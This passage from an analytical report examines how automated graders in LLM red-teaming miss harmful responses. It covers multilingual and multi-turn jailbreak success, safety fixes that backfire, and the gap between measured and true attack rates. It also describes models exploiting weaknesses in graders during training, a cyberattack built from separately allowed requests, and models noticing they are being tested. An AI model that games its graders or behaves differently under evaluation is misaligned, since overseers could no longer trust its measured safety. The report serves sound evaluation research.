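| Kiswahili | 62.3% | 63.3% | +1.0 |
| isiZulu | 49.1% | 61.7% | +12.7 |
| isiXhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% | +12.3 |

Models looked safest in isiXhosa and isiZulu in the automatic results, but they also gave more garbled or irrelevant replies in these languages, which suggests that they often failed to understand the machine-translated messages. Native speakers raised the success rate in these two languages by 12 to 13 points, or about a quarter of the original rate. (The paper's conclusion gives an increase closer to 30%, which doesn't match its own table.) Tests that relied on machine translation therefore probably understated the risk.

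Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality is the critical factor, but their data don't fully support this. Success also rose by 15 points in English, where there was nothing to translate, so some or all of the gain may come from people adapting to the model's replies. The native speakers also classified their own conversations as harmful or harmless, and each language had only 9 to 26 conversations per model. Only one native speaker took part for Kiswahili.

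These results suggest that conversation length is a bigger obstacle to spillover than language. Single-message attacks rarely succeeded in any of the five languages, while multi-turn attacks usually succeeded even in English, the language with the most safety data. The size of the difference is uncertain because the two tests used different harmful requests and the multi-turn attacks had all succeeded before.

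### Fixes that make other things worse

Safety training in several languages can make models less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to o1-mini, an OpenAI model that rarely gave unsafe responses. They trained three smaller models to imitate its responses (distillation) and tested them on Deng and colleagues' prompts, which include two languages absent from the training data.

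About a third of o1-mini's responses were borderline, meaning they were safe but discussed the sensitive subject or tried to help with part of the request. The researchers therefore repeated the training with only plain refusals. The table gives the share of prompts that drew an unsafe response.

| Model | Before training | Trained on all responses | Trained on plain refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
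| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

The small rise for Llama could be chance, but the other two increases appeared again when the researchers repeated the training. Training on plain refusals made Llama and Qwen safer than they were at the start, but Gemma still became less safe. All three models also became worse at school mathematics. Zhang, Liu and colleagues therefore blame the borderline responses only in part, and suggest that narrow training also made the models forget some of what they had learned.

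In Swahili and Javanese, which the first round of training had left out, unsafe responses fell by about 3 points in Llama but rose in Qwen. Before the training, Qwen had often answered in these languages with nonsense. Afterwards it wrote more coherently, and some of those coherent responses were harmful. A model can therefore look safe in a language only because it can't use that language well, and anything that improves its command of the language may expose the failure.

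The result for borderline responses is also relevant to graders, because a developer who uses a grader to select "safe" training examples will admit every response it passes, including some partial compliance. If even acceptable borderline answers can weaken a small model's refusals, harmful ones that a grader missed could plausibly do more damage, though Zhang, Liu and colleagues did not test this.

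An earlier attempt at multilingual training went better. Deng and colleagues had ChatGPT generate safety examples in several languages, then fine-tuned it, meaning they trained the finished model further on this small set of examples. Unsafe responses fell by about 6 percentage points for plain prompts and 21 points for prompts with the added jailbreak instruction, though the model also became less useful. Training directly on missing languages can therefore work, but the developer has to know which ones are missing.

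Even training unrelated to safety can affect a model's safety differently across languages. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) translated 1,000 harmless questions and answers into eight languages. They fine-tuned six small models on one language at a time, then tested each with 440 harmful prompts in both English and the training language.

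After training in Portuguese, Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many harmful prompts in Portuguese as before. But after training in languages other than English, it generally complied less often in English. A developer who checked only the English results would have concluded that the training was harmless or even helpful. Other models behaved differently. The smallest, Qwen3-0.6B, mostly became less compliant in both the training language and English, perhaps because it had simply become a worse model.

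Hawkins and colleagues weren't trying to make the models safer, so their results don't measure spillover from a safety fix. Their largest model also had only 4 billion parameters. But the experiment shows that, in models of this size, a change in safety measured in English doesn't always go in the same direction in other languages.

### When spillover is likely

A fix is most likely to carry over when the model already represents two prompts as requests for the same forbidden thing. A plain request in a widely used language probably meets this condition, and the novel-scene attack may too once someone translates it. Developers can look for signs of this without grading any responses, so a grader's blind spot can't distort the result. They can measure how well the model matches English sentences to their translations, as Li, Yong and Bach did, or how clearly its internal states separate harmful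 prompts from harmless ones, as Wang and colleagues did.

Fixes are less likely to help in languages with little training data, as the results for Yoruba suggest. Low failure rates in such a language may mean only that the model didn't understand the prompts, and the rates could rise as the model improves in the language. Training on clear refusals seems safer than training on borderline answers, at least in small models, but it could lead to the needless refusals that Lee and colleagues saw.

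There is little reason to expect single-turn fixes to help much in long conversations. The model may recognise a forbidden request when it arrives in one message but not when the user works towards it gradually. The results from 2024 and 2026 both fit this explanation. Reasoning about the rules might help if the model considers the whole conversation, but OpenAI's published example is a single message.

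Partial compliance is the hardest case to predict, because none of these studies measured it separately. Training a model to refuse more readily may not change a response that already opens with a refusal. When a grader's score is the reward, any spillover from fixing detected failures to undetected ones also has to outweigh any reward the model earns for harmful responses the grader misses.

A direct test would train one copy of a model on the failures caught by a grader with a known blind spot, and another copy on all the failures that people had found, including those the grader missed. People would then label both copies' responses to new prompts from inside the blind spot. If the first copy improved nearly as much as the second, spillover would have made up for the misses. None of the studies described here made this comparison.

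## Why can measured safety improve faster than real safety?

Developers usually judge a fix by how far it lowers the attack success rate, as measured by a grader. If the fix works better on the failures the grader detects than on those it misses, the measured rate falls faster than the true one. The gap can be large even if the grader's overall recall seemed acceptable before the fix.

### A fix in numbers

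Suppose a developer tests a model with 10,000 attacks, and careful human readers would call 600 of the responses harmful. Most of the transcripts are easy to grade, such as short English exchanges. The automated grader flags 90% of the harmful responses in the easy transcripts but only 20% in the hard ones, and it never flags a harmless response.

| Transcripts | Harmful | Detected | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
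| 8,000 easy | 400 | 360 | 40 |
| 2,000 hard | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| All 10,000 | 600 | 400 | 200 |

The measured attack success rate is 4.0%, the true rate is 6.0%, and overall recall is 400 out of 600, or 0.67.

The developer now trains the model on the detected failures. This removes 90% of them and changes nothing else. When the developer repeats the 10,000 attacks, the grader finds 40 harmful responses and misses the same 200 as before. The measured rate has fallen from 4% to 0.4%, while the true rate has fallen from 6% to 2.4%.

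A developer who measured the grader's recall before the fix might try to correct for missed cases by dividing the new rate by that recall, 0.67. This gives 0.6%, a quarter of the true rate, because recall has since fallen to 0.17 (40 out of 240).

The gap between measured and real safety narrows if the same fix also removes some of the failures that the grader missed, an effect called spillover. The last column of this table shows the results if it removes half of them.

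| | Before the fix | After, no spillover | After, with spillover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected failures | 400 | 40 | 40 |
| Missed failures | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| Measured rate | 4.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| True rate | 6.0% | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| Recall | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Measured rate divided by old recall | 6.0% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

The measured rate is the same in both cases, so the developer can't use it to determine whether any spillover occurred. Recall would have stayed at 0.67 only if the fix had removed the same proportion of detected and missed failures. If it had removed 90% of both, the true rate would be 0.6%, and the developer could still estimate it correctly using the old recall.

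Lee and colleagues' two main Llama runs with Jev's probability as the reward give some idea of realistic proportions. The first run reduced detected failures by 72% and missed failures by 64%. The same reductions here would bring the measured rate to 1.1% and the true rate to 1.8%. With the second run's reductions of 78% and 25%, the measured rate would be 0.9% and the true rate 2.4%. A developer choosing between the two models by measured rate would pick the more harmful one.

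Real graders also raise false alarms, which can offset the misses. Suppose the grader also flags 2% of the harmless responses. It would then flag 588 transcripts before the fix and 235 after it (without spillover), giving measured rates of 5.9% and 2.4%, both very close to the true rates. People commonly review flagged transcripts and discard the false alarms. Here, that would remove 195 of the 235 and make the measured rate less accurate by dropping it back to 0.4%.

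### Why the old recall stops working

In the example, recall falls even though the grader hasn't changed, because the fix removes the failures the grader is good at detecting and leaves mostly those it is bad at detecting.

Measuring recall separately for easy and hard transcripts would not solve this. After the fix, the easy group contains 36 detected failures and 40 missed ones, so recall there has fallen from 0.9 to 0.47. In the hard group, recall has fallen from 0.2 to 0.02. The grader missed those 40 easy-looking transcripts because of something that the developer's two categories don't capture.

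Medical researchers call a similar problem the spectrum effect, in which a test performs differently in different groups of patients. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains that a test developed where a disease is common will typically catch a smaller share of cases in groups where it is rarer. Similarly, a successful fix makes harmful responses rarer and leaves the ones that are harder to detect.

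Statisticians can correct a measured rate for known grading errors, most simply by dividing it by the grader's recall. But *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing a grader's old error rates is justified only if they stay effectively the same from one model to the next. There is good reason to doubt that they stay the same after a model goes through safety training.

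A small difference in how accurately a grader judges two versions of a product can reverse the result of the comparison. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives an example in which the grader recognises 90% of the old version's good answers but only 87% of the new version's. The new version is actually 2.0 percentage points better, but the grader scores it 0.25 points lower. Testing more questions would make the result more precise without removing the bias. To estimate the bias, people have to label samples from both versions.

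In safety testing, the grader's errors can easily favour the new model. Suppose training removes none of the 600 harmful responses but teaches the model to open more of them with a warning, which lowers the grader's recall from 0.67 to 0.50. The measured rate of harmful responses would fall from 4.0% to 3.0%, and the developer would record a 25% improvement.

Training against a grader can greatly reduce its recall. In one of the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the checking program accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the right one. By about step 50 of training, it accepted nearly every wrong answer the model wrote. The program's rules had not changed, but the model had learned to make mistakes that satisfied them.

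### A floor under the true rate

The developer in the example could repeat the fix, training each time on the failures the grader still detects. Without spillover, the second round would leave 4 detected failures and the third would leave less than one. The 200 missed failures would remain, so the true failure rate would approach 2.0% as the measured rate approached zero.

To generalise this, let *e* be the true failure rate before any fix and *m* the grader's miss rate, which is 1 minus its recall. The detected failures make up *e*(1 − *m*) of all responses and the missed ones *em*. If each round removes a fraction *c* of the detected failures and nothing else, the true rate after *t* rounds is

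*e*(1 − *m*)(1 − *c*)^*t* + *em*

As the rounds continue, the first term shrinks towards zero but the second doesn't change, so the true failure rate approaches *em*, the initial failure rate times the initial miss rate. In the example, that is 6.0% × 1/3 = 2.0%.

After one round, the same expression simplifies to *e*(1 − *rc*), where *r* is recall. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, tested a version of this formula on language models answering chemistry questions. Their version adds a term for correct answers that become wrong after a false alarm. A program checked each answer against scientific databases. When it found an error, it gave the model the correct value and asked again.

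For molecular formulas, the models started with an error rate of 22%. The program caught 82% of the errors, and the models corrected 97% of those. The expression predicts a final error rate of 4.5%, and the researchers observed 4%. For formation energies, another property of compounds, the program caught only 19% of the errors, and the error rate fell from 31% to 24%. In every category, the models corrected at least 80% of the errors they were told about, so detection limited how much they improved.

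In an extreme case, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote its formulas with special subscript characters that the program couldn't read. Recall was close to zero, and the model's error rate stayed at about 50%. These results support the arithmetic, but the loop corrected individual answers without training the models, so spillover could not occur.

The floor also depends on the grader missing the same failures every time. Suppose each harmful response in the hard group had a fresh 20% chance of detection in every round. Each round would then remove 18% of the failures remaining in that group, leaving only about 27 of the original 200 after ten rounds. With more rounds, the number would keep falling toward zero, although slowly.

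Real graders probably fall between these cases. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models each failure as having its own chance of being missed. Repeated checks then catch the failures that the grader has a moderate chance of detecting and leave those it nearly always misses. The paper also argues that this chance has to be measured on the tested model's own errors, since a grader can do well on random errors but badly on the kind that model tends to make.

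Zhang's coding experiment shows how persistent misses can be when the grader is a fixed set of tests. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the model and identified the tasks whose tests let wrong programs through. During training, 45.9% of the rewarded programs on those tasks failed a stricter set of tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. A language model grader's verdicts are less repeatable than those of fixed tests, so its misses may be somewhat less persistent.

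### How spillover lowers the floor

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, derive the same floor and then add spillover. They assume that whenever training removes some detected failures, a proportional number of missed ones disappear too. If *g* missed failures disappear for each detected one that training removes, the floor becomes

*em* − *g* × *e*(1 − *m*)

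or zero, if that is negative.

In the example with spillover, the fix removed 360 detected failures and 100 missed ones, so *g* is about 0.28. Further rounds would lower the true failure rate from 1.4% to a floor of about 0.9%. If *g* were 0.5 or more, so that removing two detected failures always removed at least one missed failure too, the floor would be zero.

This makes the floor quite sensitive to something developers rarely measure. The floor also depends on whether spillover stops once the grader has little left to detect. If every new round halved the remaining missed failures, the true rate would eventually approach zero too. Such steady halving seems unlikely when a round has only four new failures to train on, unless the developer keeps adding other safety data.

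The floor is also too optimistic if training increases the harm that the grader misses, as it did in Lee and colleagues' runs with Jev's yes/no reward. Rajput and colleagues expect a similar risk when developers use accepted responses as training examples, because some of those responses are harmful ones that the grader missed, and the model learns to repeat them.

To estimate how much harm remains after a repair like the one in ARES, a developer would need to know the miss rate before the repair and how much the repair affected failures it did not target.

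### A test on problems with known answers

Rajput and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they could count the grader's misses. To save money, a small model answered every question, a grader checked the answers, and a stronger model replaced any answer the grader rejected. They trained the small model on these replacements, hoping it would need fewer of them over time. When the grader accepted a wrong answer, the small model got no correction to train on, just as a missed failure in red-teaming never enters the repair data.

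The researchers used school mathematics problems. They gave the grader, GPT-4o mini, each problem and the working of the small model, Qwen2.5-7B, but not the correct answer. A separate program compared the final answers with the correct ones, but the researchers did not use its results in training or to decide which answers to replace. They measured error on 300 problems held out of training.

According to the grader, about 3% of the answers a user would receive were wrong, and this figure hardly changed from round to round. The true error rate ranged from 14% to 32%. Without training, the true rate stayed near 13%, so the loop had made the small model worse, and the measured rate did not show this.

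Part of this result follows from how the researchers measured error. Users receive either answers that the grader accepted or replacements for answers it rejected. When the same grader checks them again, it should accept the first kind again, so nearly all of the measured error comes from the replacements. An attack success rate, by contrast, counts the responses that the grader rejected. It would probably have risen as the small model got worse, though by less than the true error. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against checking a system with the grader that already filters its output, but weaker evidence about red-teaming.

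The experiment is also limited because it used only one random seed, so the exact path of the true error could differ in another run, though the researchers argue that the gap is far too large to be due to chance. Another limit is that mathematics differs from safety, where a model can refuse and people often disagree about what counts as harmful.

The main limitation is that training damaged the models. Rajput and colleagues tried replacement answers from several stronger models, but the small models got worse every time. With enough rounds they collapsed, because training on the hardest and most unfamiliar examples broke the format of their answers. If the format began to break in earlier rounds, the checking program may have marked some correct answers as wrong, making the true error look larger than it was. A floor can appear only when training removes the detected errors, so these runs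 couldn't test whether one exists.

### Better models, subtler errors

Rajput and colleagues found that a grader can miss a larger share of a bigger model's errors even without training. They used GPT-4o mini to grade answers from untrained Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest model, which had 0.5 billion parameters, and 55% of those from the 14-billion-parameter model. Between 7 and 32 billion parameters, the differences were small enough to be chance.

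*Variation in Verification* (2025) reports the same pattern and examines the cause. Weak models often make errors that show on the surface, such as contradicting themselves, and a grader can notice those without solving the problem. Strong models are more likely to make one mistake early and then reason consistently from it. According to Gupta and Joshi's review, a grader in that study caught 68% of a weak model's errors but only 17% of a stronger model's. (These figures are almost the same as the recall before and after the fix in the invented example, but that is a coincidence.)

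Stronger models usually make fewer errors in total, so a higher miss rate doesn't necessarily mean more missed errors. But a higher miss rate does give developers another reason to remeasure recall when they replace or improve a model. It is unclear how far this applies to safety. A stronger model's harmful answers may be subtler, but they may also be more detailed, and detailed instructions for a crime should be easier to recognise than vague ones.

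### The floor in simulation

Because the real training failed, Rajput and colleagues tested the floor in a simulation. A simple program learned to sort artificial data into ten classes, and a grader checked its answers. The grader accepted every answer in a region covering 70% of the data and was strict elsewhere. The researchers ran eight rounds of training and repeated the process with 20 random seeds.

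At the start, the program got 43.8% of its answers wrong, and the grader missed 76.4% of those errors. The formula without spillover therefore gives a minimum error rate of 33.4%. After training, 24.9% of the answers that a user would receive were wrong, but the grader's estimate was 4.6%. Spillover accounts for the difference between 33.4% and 24.9%. With a perfect grader, the error rate fell to zero.

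When the researchers also trained the program on its own accepted answers, the error levelled off at 29.6%. They had expected that reusing the missed errors might push it above 33.4%, but spillover was too strong. In the same simulation, extra graders and random checks lowered the error floor but did not remove it.

The grader's estimate stayed roughly flat while the true error fell, so the gap between them narrowed. The estimate again covered only the answers left after the grader had rejected some, so this result does not rule out measured safety improving faster than real safety. The published results can be used to calculate something closer to an attack success rate, the share of all answers that were wrong and that the grader rejected. This share fell from 10.3% to about 5.5%, or by nearly half. The share of all answers that were wrong, including those the grader missed, fell from 43.8%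 to 30.4%, or by less than a third. By this measure, the wrong answers the grader detected in the simulation fell proportionally faster than all wrong answers.

Rajput and colleagues acknowledge that a floor was almost bound to appear because they built the simulation so that errors in the accepted region never entered the training data. The size of the spillover is more informative, but it depends on how easily this program generalises, and a language model could behave quite differently.

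### When training does help

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) present evidence from real training that did improve a model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and scientific questions. GPT-4o mini checked each answer against a list of criteria, and its verdicts determined the reward. Three much stronger models judged the same answers against the same criteria, but their verdicts did not affect the training.

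The scores GPT-4o mini gave rose sharply in both subjects, while the stronger models' scores rose much less and then levelled off. The researchers compared each checkpoint with the one before to find criteria that GPT-4o mini newly counted as met. In medicine, all three stronger models rejected 39% of these new credits early in training and 65% by the end. In science, the figure rose from 63% to 75%. Later gains in the measured score were therefore less likely to be real than earlier ones.

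The grader, GPT-4o mini, made largely the same kinds of mistakes throughout training. For instance, it might give full credit to an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements. The model being trained produced more answers that exploited these weaknesses, which suggests that the grader's misses were persistent.

HealthBench, an outside test of medical answers, showed the same divergence. The model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, even though the score GPT-4o mini gave it was still at or near its highest. When a more accurate grader supplied the reward, the model kept improving on HealthBench until the end of training.

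The stronger models can also make mistakes, and these experiments measured the quality of answers rather than their harmfulness. The divergence may be smaller in safety training, where refusing usually earns full reward. The divergence was smaller in the first of Lee and colleagues' two runs.

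## What can published risk estimates tell us if the grader misses failures?

A published attack success rate depends on how often a model gives harmful responses and how the grader labels them. With the grader's error rates, a short calculation can separate the two. Developers seldom publish those rates, but the calculation still shows which claims a blind spot would distort most.

### Correcting a rate for grading errors

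Let *p* be the true share of harmful responses, *r* the grader's recall and *s* its specificity, meaning the share of harmless responses that it labels safe. The grader flags a fraction *r* of the harmful responses and a fraction 1 − *s* of the harmless ones, so the share it flags overall is

*q* = *pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)

Solving for *p* gives the standard correction:

*p* = (*q* + *s* − 1) / (*r* + *s* − 1)

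Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. The first invented grader in this report flagged 90 of 1,000 responses, catching 70 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flagging 20 of the 900 harmless ones. With *q* = 0.09, *r* = 0.70 and *s* = 0.978, the formula gives 0.068 / 0.678, or 10%, which is the true rate.

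The correction assumes that error rates measured on a labelled sample also hold for the transcripts in question. They probably won't hold after a fix, and they can also change with the mix of transcripts. The invented grader's recall was 0.70 when a fifth of the harmful transcripts were in its blind spot. If half had been in the blind spot, its recall would have been about 0.48. A recall figure from a mostly English sample is therefore a poor basis for correcting a multilingual test.

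The formula also becomes unreliable when *r* + *s* is close to 1. The grader then flags harmful and harmless responses about equally often, and because the formula divides by a number near zero, a small error in *r* or *s* causes a large error in *p*.

### When comparisons are safer than rates

Suppose a grader has the same recall and specificity on two sets of responses. Subtracting one measured rate from the other gives

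*q*₁ − *q*₂ = (*p*₁ − *p*₂)(*r* + *s* − 1)

As long as *r* + *s* is above 1, the measured difference has the right sign but is too small. The invented grader would shrink a true gap of 10 percentage points to 6.8. So a mediocre grader can still rank two models correctly, even if the absolute rate it gives each model is wrong.

This protection no longer holds if the error rates differ between the two sets. They may differ before and after a fix, between languages, or between models that write in different styles.

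### When people check only flagged responses

Verification bias arises in medical research when a patient's test result affects whether doctors check the diagnosis. If they check only positive results, they never find the cases the test missed. The same bias arises in red-teaming when people read only the transcripts that a grader flagged. Every harmful response they find is one it caught, so the grader's recall looks perfect.

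Reading a sample of the passed transcripts helps only if people account for the sampling rate. Suppose they read all 90 transcripts that the invented grader flagged and a random tenth of the 910 it passed. They would find 70 harmful responses among the flagged transcripts and about 3 among the passed ones. Counting these equally gives a recall of 70 out of 73, or 96%. But each of the 3 represents ten harmful responses among all the passed transcripts, so the right estimate is 70 out of 100, or 70%.

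*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is a large study in which people checked only the responses that an automated grader had flagged. It used five methods to attack four open models with 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, and scored the responses with the StrongREJECT grader. People then labelled 6,642 of the flagged responses on a scale from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A score of 3 or higher counted as harmful, which included partial compliance and even instructions that would not work.

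By this fairly broad definition, only 1,437 of the flagged responses, or 22%, were harmful. The other 5,205 were false alarms. (The paper's text says 78% were harmful and 22% harmless, but its counts show the reverse.) Grading errors can therefore also make published attack success rates much too high.

False alarms distort risk estimates more when an attack makes many attempts. Researchers usually count an attack on a request as successful if the grader flags any of the responses. One of the five methods, Best-of-N, sends randomly altered versions of a request up to 10,000 times. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, it will flag at least one of 1,000 harmless responses 63% of the time, and at least one of 10,000 almost always. Random misses matter less in such a test because the grader has many chances to catch a harmful response, but a blind spot still matters if it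 covers all the harmful responses to a request.

To correct for false alarms, the researchers multiplied each attack success rate by the grader's precision, the share of its alarms that were right. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of any attack but the lowest corrected rate.

This correction can only lower a rate, because it leaves out misses. The full version is

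*p* = *q* × precision / *r*

For the invented grader, precision is 70 out of 90, or 0.78. Multiplying the measured 9% by 0.78 gives 7%, which is further from the true 10% than the original 9%. Dividing that 7% by the recall of 0.70 gives 10%. The corrected rates in *A Coin Flip for Safety* are therefore reliable only if StrongREJECT missed very little, and nobody measured how much it missed.

The researchers left out the responses the grader passed because nearly all would have been refusals or nonsense, and labelling them would have used up the budget. But rare misses can add up in a set that large. If the grader passed a million responses and one in 500 was harmful, it missed 2,000 harmful responses, more than people found in the whole study.

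The same selection affects the paper's best-known result, that graders do little better than chance. The researchers tested four other graders on 2,746 of the labelled responses, half of them harmful, and average accuracy was only slightly above 50%. But StrongREJECT had already misjudged every harmless response in this set, and the set included few of the plain refusals that make up most real test results. The graders would probably be right far more often on an ordinary mix. The harmful half is unrepresentative too, since it contains only responses that at least one grader had identified as harmful, so a blind spot that StrongREJECT shares with the others would not appear in it.

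The accuracy figures are more useful for comparing models. When the attacker asked for harmful content without disguise, the HarmBench grader correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. If half the responses in a set are harmful, accuracy is the average of recall (*r*) and specificity (*s*), so *r* + *s* − 1 would be −0.10 for Llama and 0.16 for Gemma. These values apply only to this unusual sample, but they suggest that one grader can have quite different error rates on two models, even under the same attack.

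### A miss rate with the wrong denominator

Some researchers do check passed responses, but readers can still misunderstand the error rates they publish. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, Said and Sani (2025) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 with harmful requests in English and Hausa, a widely spoken West African language. They phrased each request in several tenses. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded all 1,440 responses and labelled 64.8% unsafe. Two experts then labelled a random sample of 270 responses.

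Said and Sani report a false negative rate of 9.6% for the grader and conclude that it misses one violation in ten. But 9.6% is 26 misses divided by all 270 responses, including the harmless ones. A miss rate should be a share of the harmful responses only. Said and Sani don't publish the number of harmful responses, but their other figures imply it. The grader and the experts disagreed on 36 responses, and 26 of those were misses, so the other 10 were false alarms. At a precision of 94.4%, 10 false alarms imply that the grader correctly flagged about 168 responses.

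| | Experts: harmful | Experts: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Grader: unsafe | about 168 | 10 |
| Grader: safe | 26 | about 66 |

The grader missed 26 of about 194 harmful responses, or 13%. Its published false positive rate of 3.7% is also too low, because it is a share of all responses rather than of the harmless ones. The grader wrongly flagged about 13% of the roughly 76 harmless responses.

With these figures, the correction raises the overall attack success rate from 64.8% to about 70%, which fits Said and Sani's view that their published rates are lower bounds. But not all of their rates are lower bounds, because this grader understates harm only when more than about half of the responses are harmful. Below that, harmless responses are common enough that false alarms outnumber misses.

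For example, the grader labelled 23.3% of Claude's responses to future-tense requests in Hausa as unsafe. If its error rates were the same there as in the whole sample, the corrected rate would be about 14%. Someone who treated the published 9.6% and 3.7% as true error rates would get 23% and conclude that no correction was needed. The 14% is uncertain because it is based on 60 responses and on error rates from a small sample.

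The language comparison depends on assumptions too. By the grader's labels, GPT-5.1 was less safe in Hausa than in English, but Claude was safer, with 44.6% safe responses in Hausa and 37.1% in English. Said and Sani suggest that Claude becomes more cautious when it is unsure of the language. A grader that missed more harm in Hausa would also produce this result. If its specificity were the same in both languages and its recall were 0.87 in English, a recall of about 0.76 in Hausa would account for the whole difference. The experts' labels could show whether this happened, but the paper doesn't split them by language. Claude could well be safer in Hausa, because Zhang, Patel and colleagues found some models safest outside English, and their own reading of the responses supported the labels.

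The choice of grader may also have affected the ranking of the three models. GPT-4o graded 150 of the responses as a second opinion. Both it and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated 40% of Claude's responses as safe, but GPT-4o rated 18% of Gemini 3 Pro's as safe, while Gemini 2.5 Flash rated 26% as safe. Said and Sani attribute this difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash's bias towards a related model. If the sample contained 50 responses from each model, the difference is four responses, which could easily be chance.

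### What developers publish

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports how the model responded to single harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds to every conversation), 94.67% of responses were harmless. With the system prompt used on the claude.ai website, 99.53% were harmless. Anthropic announced an upgrade to the model in November, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

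Each figure combines all seven languages. If they had equal weight, an average failure rate of 5.33% could mean 3% in six languages and about 19% in the seventh. A gap that large may be unlikely, since *Section 8*, an online summary of the card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports minimal differences between seven languages. But that comparison includes only failures the grader flagged. Measured rates would also be equal if a model failed twice as often in one language and the grader's recall there was half as high. All seven are major languages, so even separate results would reveal little about Hausa or Yoruba.

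Anthropic gives a margin of 0.73 percentage points either way for the 94.67%, but grading errors could matter much more. The table applies the correction to the measured failure rate of 5.33%, using invented error rates for the grader.

| Recall | Specificity | True failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.3% |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 4.9% |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.4% |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 10.7% |

When the measured failure rate is low, a grader's false alarms matter as much as the failures it misses. The measured rate on claude.ai was 0.47%, so wrongly flagging one harmless response in 200 could account for every recorded failure.

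Anthropic's description of the failures suggests that false alarms may be the bigger problem here. Many of the failures came from requests about illegal drugs, where the model refused the explicit request but then gave related practical detail. In one case, it declined to name an injection dose but explained how to make an injection safer. Anthropic says it deliberately grades this test conservatively and that many of the flagged responses discouraged drug use. The grading caught at least some responses that refused first and then helped, which is some evidence against the hypothesis. Without a recall figure, nobody outside the company can tell what share it caught.

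For longer conversations, Anthropic's policy experts write a description of a user, including the user's aims and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 plays that user. Each conversation is scored against a rubric for its subject and passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. In the child safety tests, the model safely handled 99.90% of single harmful requests sent without a system prompt, but passed only 84% of conversations. These figures are not strictly comparable, because a conversation gives the model more chances to fail, but the lower one does show that the grading catches failures in long conversations. A new test on influence operations, such as running networks of fake citizens online, counts even partial help as harmful.

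In these sections, Anthropic does not name the grader, state the language of the conversations or report any recall figures, but it refers readers to an earlier card for more on its methods. Policy experts also read transcripts in each subject area and found, for example, that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. Their reading could expose failures that the grader missed if they read enough of the transcripts it passed, but Anthropic does not report how many of those they read.

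Scoring each conversation separately also misses harm that a user assembles across several conversations. Outside testers from Trajectory Labs tried to get Fable 5.1 to write working cyberattacks. In ten sessions, they split the task into smaller requests that Anthropic's policy allows. Four of these sessions led to a working attack, though only with help from a weaker model. Even a perfect grader could pass each of those requests individually.

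OpenAI reports different measures for GPT-6 Astra. In its multi-turn jailbreak tests, an attacker adapts to the model's answers, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts. As with Best-of-N, more attempts make it more likely that a false alarm will affect the result. With 50 attempts, a false-alarm rate of 1% would make a perfectly safe model appear to fail about 39% of the time. For its simulated conversations about mental health, OpenAI reports the share of the model's messages that comply with its policies. A model that gave one harmful reply out of 20 in every conversation would score 95% by this measure, but 0% if each conversation had to be safe throughout, as in Anthropic's tests.

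OpenAI warns that its graders, policies and test data change over time, so readers generally shouldn't compare scores from different system cards. Comparing its scores with another company's is even harder. OpenAI describes no breakdown by language for its tests of harmful requests and jailbreaks, and it gives no recall for the graders used in them. But in the same card, it uses recall to assess the monitors that look for misbehaviour in the model's reasoning and actions, so it already knows how to measure and discuss recall.

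### When a test finds no harm

A result of zero failures can look like the strongest evidence of safety. If the true failure rate is *p* and the grader has recall *r* and raises no false alarms, the chance that it flags nothing in *n* independent tests is

(1 − *pr*)^*n*

Setting this to 5% gives a rough upper limit on the failure rate of 3 / (*nr*). Anthropic's influence-operations test has 160 conversations, ten for each of sixteen scenarios. If a grader flagged none of them, the true failure rate could be as high as 1.9% if the grader had perfect recall, and about 9% if its recall were 0.2. The real limits would be higher, because conversations based on the same scenario resemble each other and provide less information than independent ones.

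Bengio and colleagues warn that failing to find a risk does not show that the risk is low, and this warning applies even to a large test. They also raise problems that better grading alone would not solve. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

For example, when Apollo Research, an outside group, tested GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage, it found little in some tests. But in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning the model did, the model's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo also had only three days for its tests, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment.

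## Would better or more varied graders close the gap?

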